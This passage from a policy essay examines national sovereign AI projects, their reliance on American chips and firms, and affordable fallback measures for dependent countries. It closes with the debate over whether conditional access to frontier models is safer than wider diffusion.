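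National AI projects show the same dependence. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* indexes government-backed projects to develop a country's own computing, models or data. The April 2026 edition listed 139 projects, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, and the August update listed 184. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all infrastructure and model projects openly rely on American firms. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects, so a government that replaces an American cloud provider with a national data centre can still depend on an American chip designer.

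The growth of these projects is weak evidence of a reaction to the diffusion rule. CNAS finds that infrastructure projects began to accelerate in mid-2024, before BIS published the rule, and governments also want the projects to bring jobs and models that work in their own languages. The most direct sign of distrust is the models that countries train from scratch. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that more countries are training such models because they fear that foreign suppliers will cut them off, and that these models now make up about 40 per cent of all model projects.

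They are far behind the frontier. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained one of the larger ones, A.X K1, for South Korea's government programme. It used up to 1,536 H200 chips for about 73 days:

1,536 × 15,800 ≈ 24.3 million TPP

A single Tier 2 company could have imported that many chips in a year under the diffusion rule's small-order exception. The index lists the model with 33 billion active weights and about 10 trillion tokens of training text, which implies roughly 2 × 10^24 training operations, a fiftieth of the threshold above which the rule controlled model weights. National models of this kind would have fallen well within the rule's limits, and they do little to weaken a controlling state's position at the frontier.

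They can still be useful. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model translated them better than one of Meta's Llama models. Open-weight models a few months behind the frontier can do even more. So the last premise holds only for some purposes. A ministry that needs translation already has a good substitute, but a team defending a power grid against the newest models may not.

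### What dependent countries can buy

Woodward and Rogoyski accept that countries with little AI capability cannot train frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 chips alone costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and they expect single training runs to cost over $1 billion by 2027. They recommend cheaper measures that would keep essential services working if access is cut off. The costs below are their order-of-magnitude estimates.

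| Measure | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centres that run open or licensed models for government and vital services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Needs imported chips |
| Open models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Needs someone else to keep publishing good models |
| Staff who can test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Skilled people may move abroad |
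| Legal control over data and power to audit systems | Modest | Does not supply a model |

They also advise important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to practise switching to a model run domestically. Governments should keep copies of the weights instead of relying on a website to host them, because there were reports in July 2026 that Washington might restrict Chinese open models. Governments also need machines to run the models. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 AI chips, which would cost about $2 million at $30,000 each, and a service with many users would need several sets of that size.

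Britain shows the limits of this approach. It has strong researchers and a respected AI testing institute, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about five megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain can pay for a fallback but cannot, on its own, buy guaranteed access to American models. They want dependent countries to negotiate for that access, together if possible, and to ask for published criteria, advance consultation, remedies, and exemptions for allies. This advice is hard to reconcile with their point about GPS, that such promises are never fully credible. It makes sense mainly with the fallback, because a country that can manage for a few months without American models can bargain more patiently.

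Others think that middle powers should develop advanced AI themselves. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), co-written by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, urges them to pool computing power, data and talent. Under its plan, these countries would pursue promising methods that do not depend on matching the leaders' scale, and sell reliable AI to industries that need control over their tools. Leicht wrote in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers can't build frontier AI. But in a later interview, which Reed summarises, he called for allied democracies to build their own frontier models at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That is well over twice the €200 billion that the European Union hopes to raise for its whole AI investment programme, and the countries would still have to buy the chips.

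### The case for conditional access

Some analysts think control by a leading state is the safest arrangement available, and would regard several of the five premises as advantages. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control", popular among national security officials who expect AI to become much more powerful soon. These officials think the danger of spreading such systems beyond a few close allies outweighs the benefit of more exports. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, IAPS called for a strong successor to the diffusion rule. It wanted importing countries, including allies, to uphold American export controls or face strict limits, and it wanted better protection for models stored abroad.

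The argument for limiting access is that nobody can undo a leak, and every additional holder of a dangerous model makes one more likely. A developer far ahead of its rivals can also take the time to stop and test a model, while one in a close race may not. Forethought, which generally wants middle powers to have more influence, accepts that a world with several strong AI powers could be more prone to war and reckless competition, and less able to prevent biological attacks. Conditional access reduces these risks compared with unrestricted sales and, unlike keeping the technology at home, lets foreign users such as a hospital in Warsaw use it.

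Forethought notes that if one country dominates the world and its political system fails, the failure is global. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if restrictions stop poorer countries from getting open models legitimately and there is no supervised alternative, those countries will turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and tools that their governments cannot inspect. His evidence of smuggling and unauthorised software use shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions increase total risk.

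The safety argument also doesn't justify everything the United States has done. It can justify secure buildings, inspections, a refusal to hand over weights and, in an emergency, an order without notice. It doesn't justify BIS withholding its reasons for excluding Portugal, or a British hospital having no official to ask when it loses access to a model. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that developers and governments prepare schemes that preserve access for allied cyber defenders even when everyone else loses it. CNAS, whose analysts want other countries to keep building on American technology, advises Washington to make access more predictable and transparent. BIS could have adopted both ideas in January 2025 without raising any caps.
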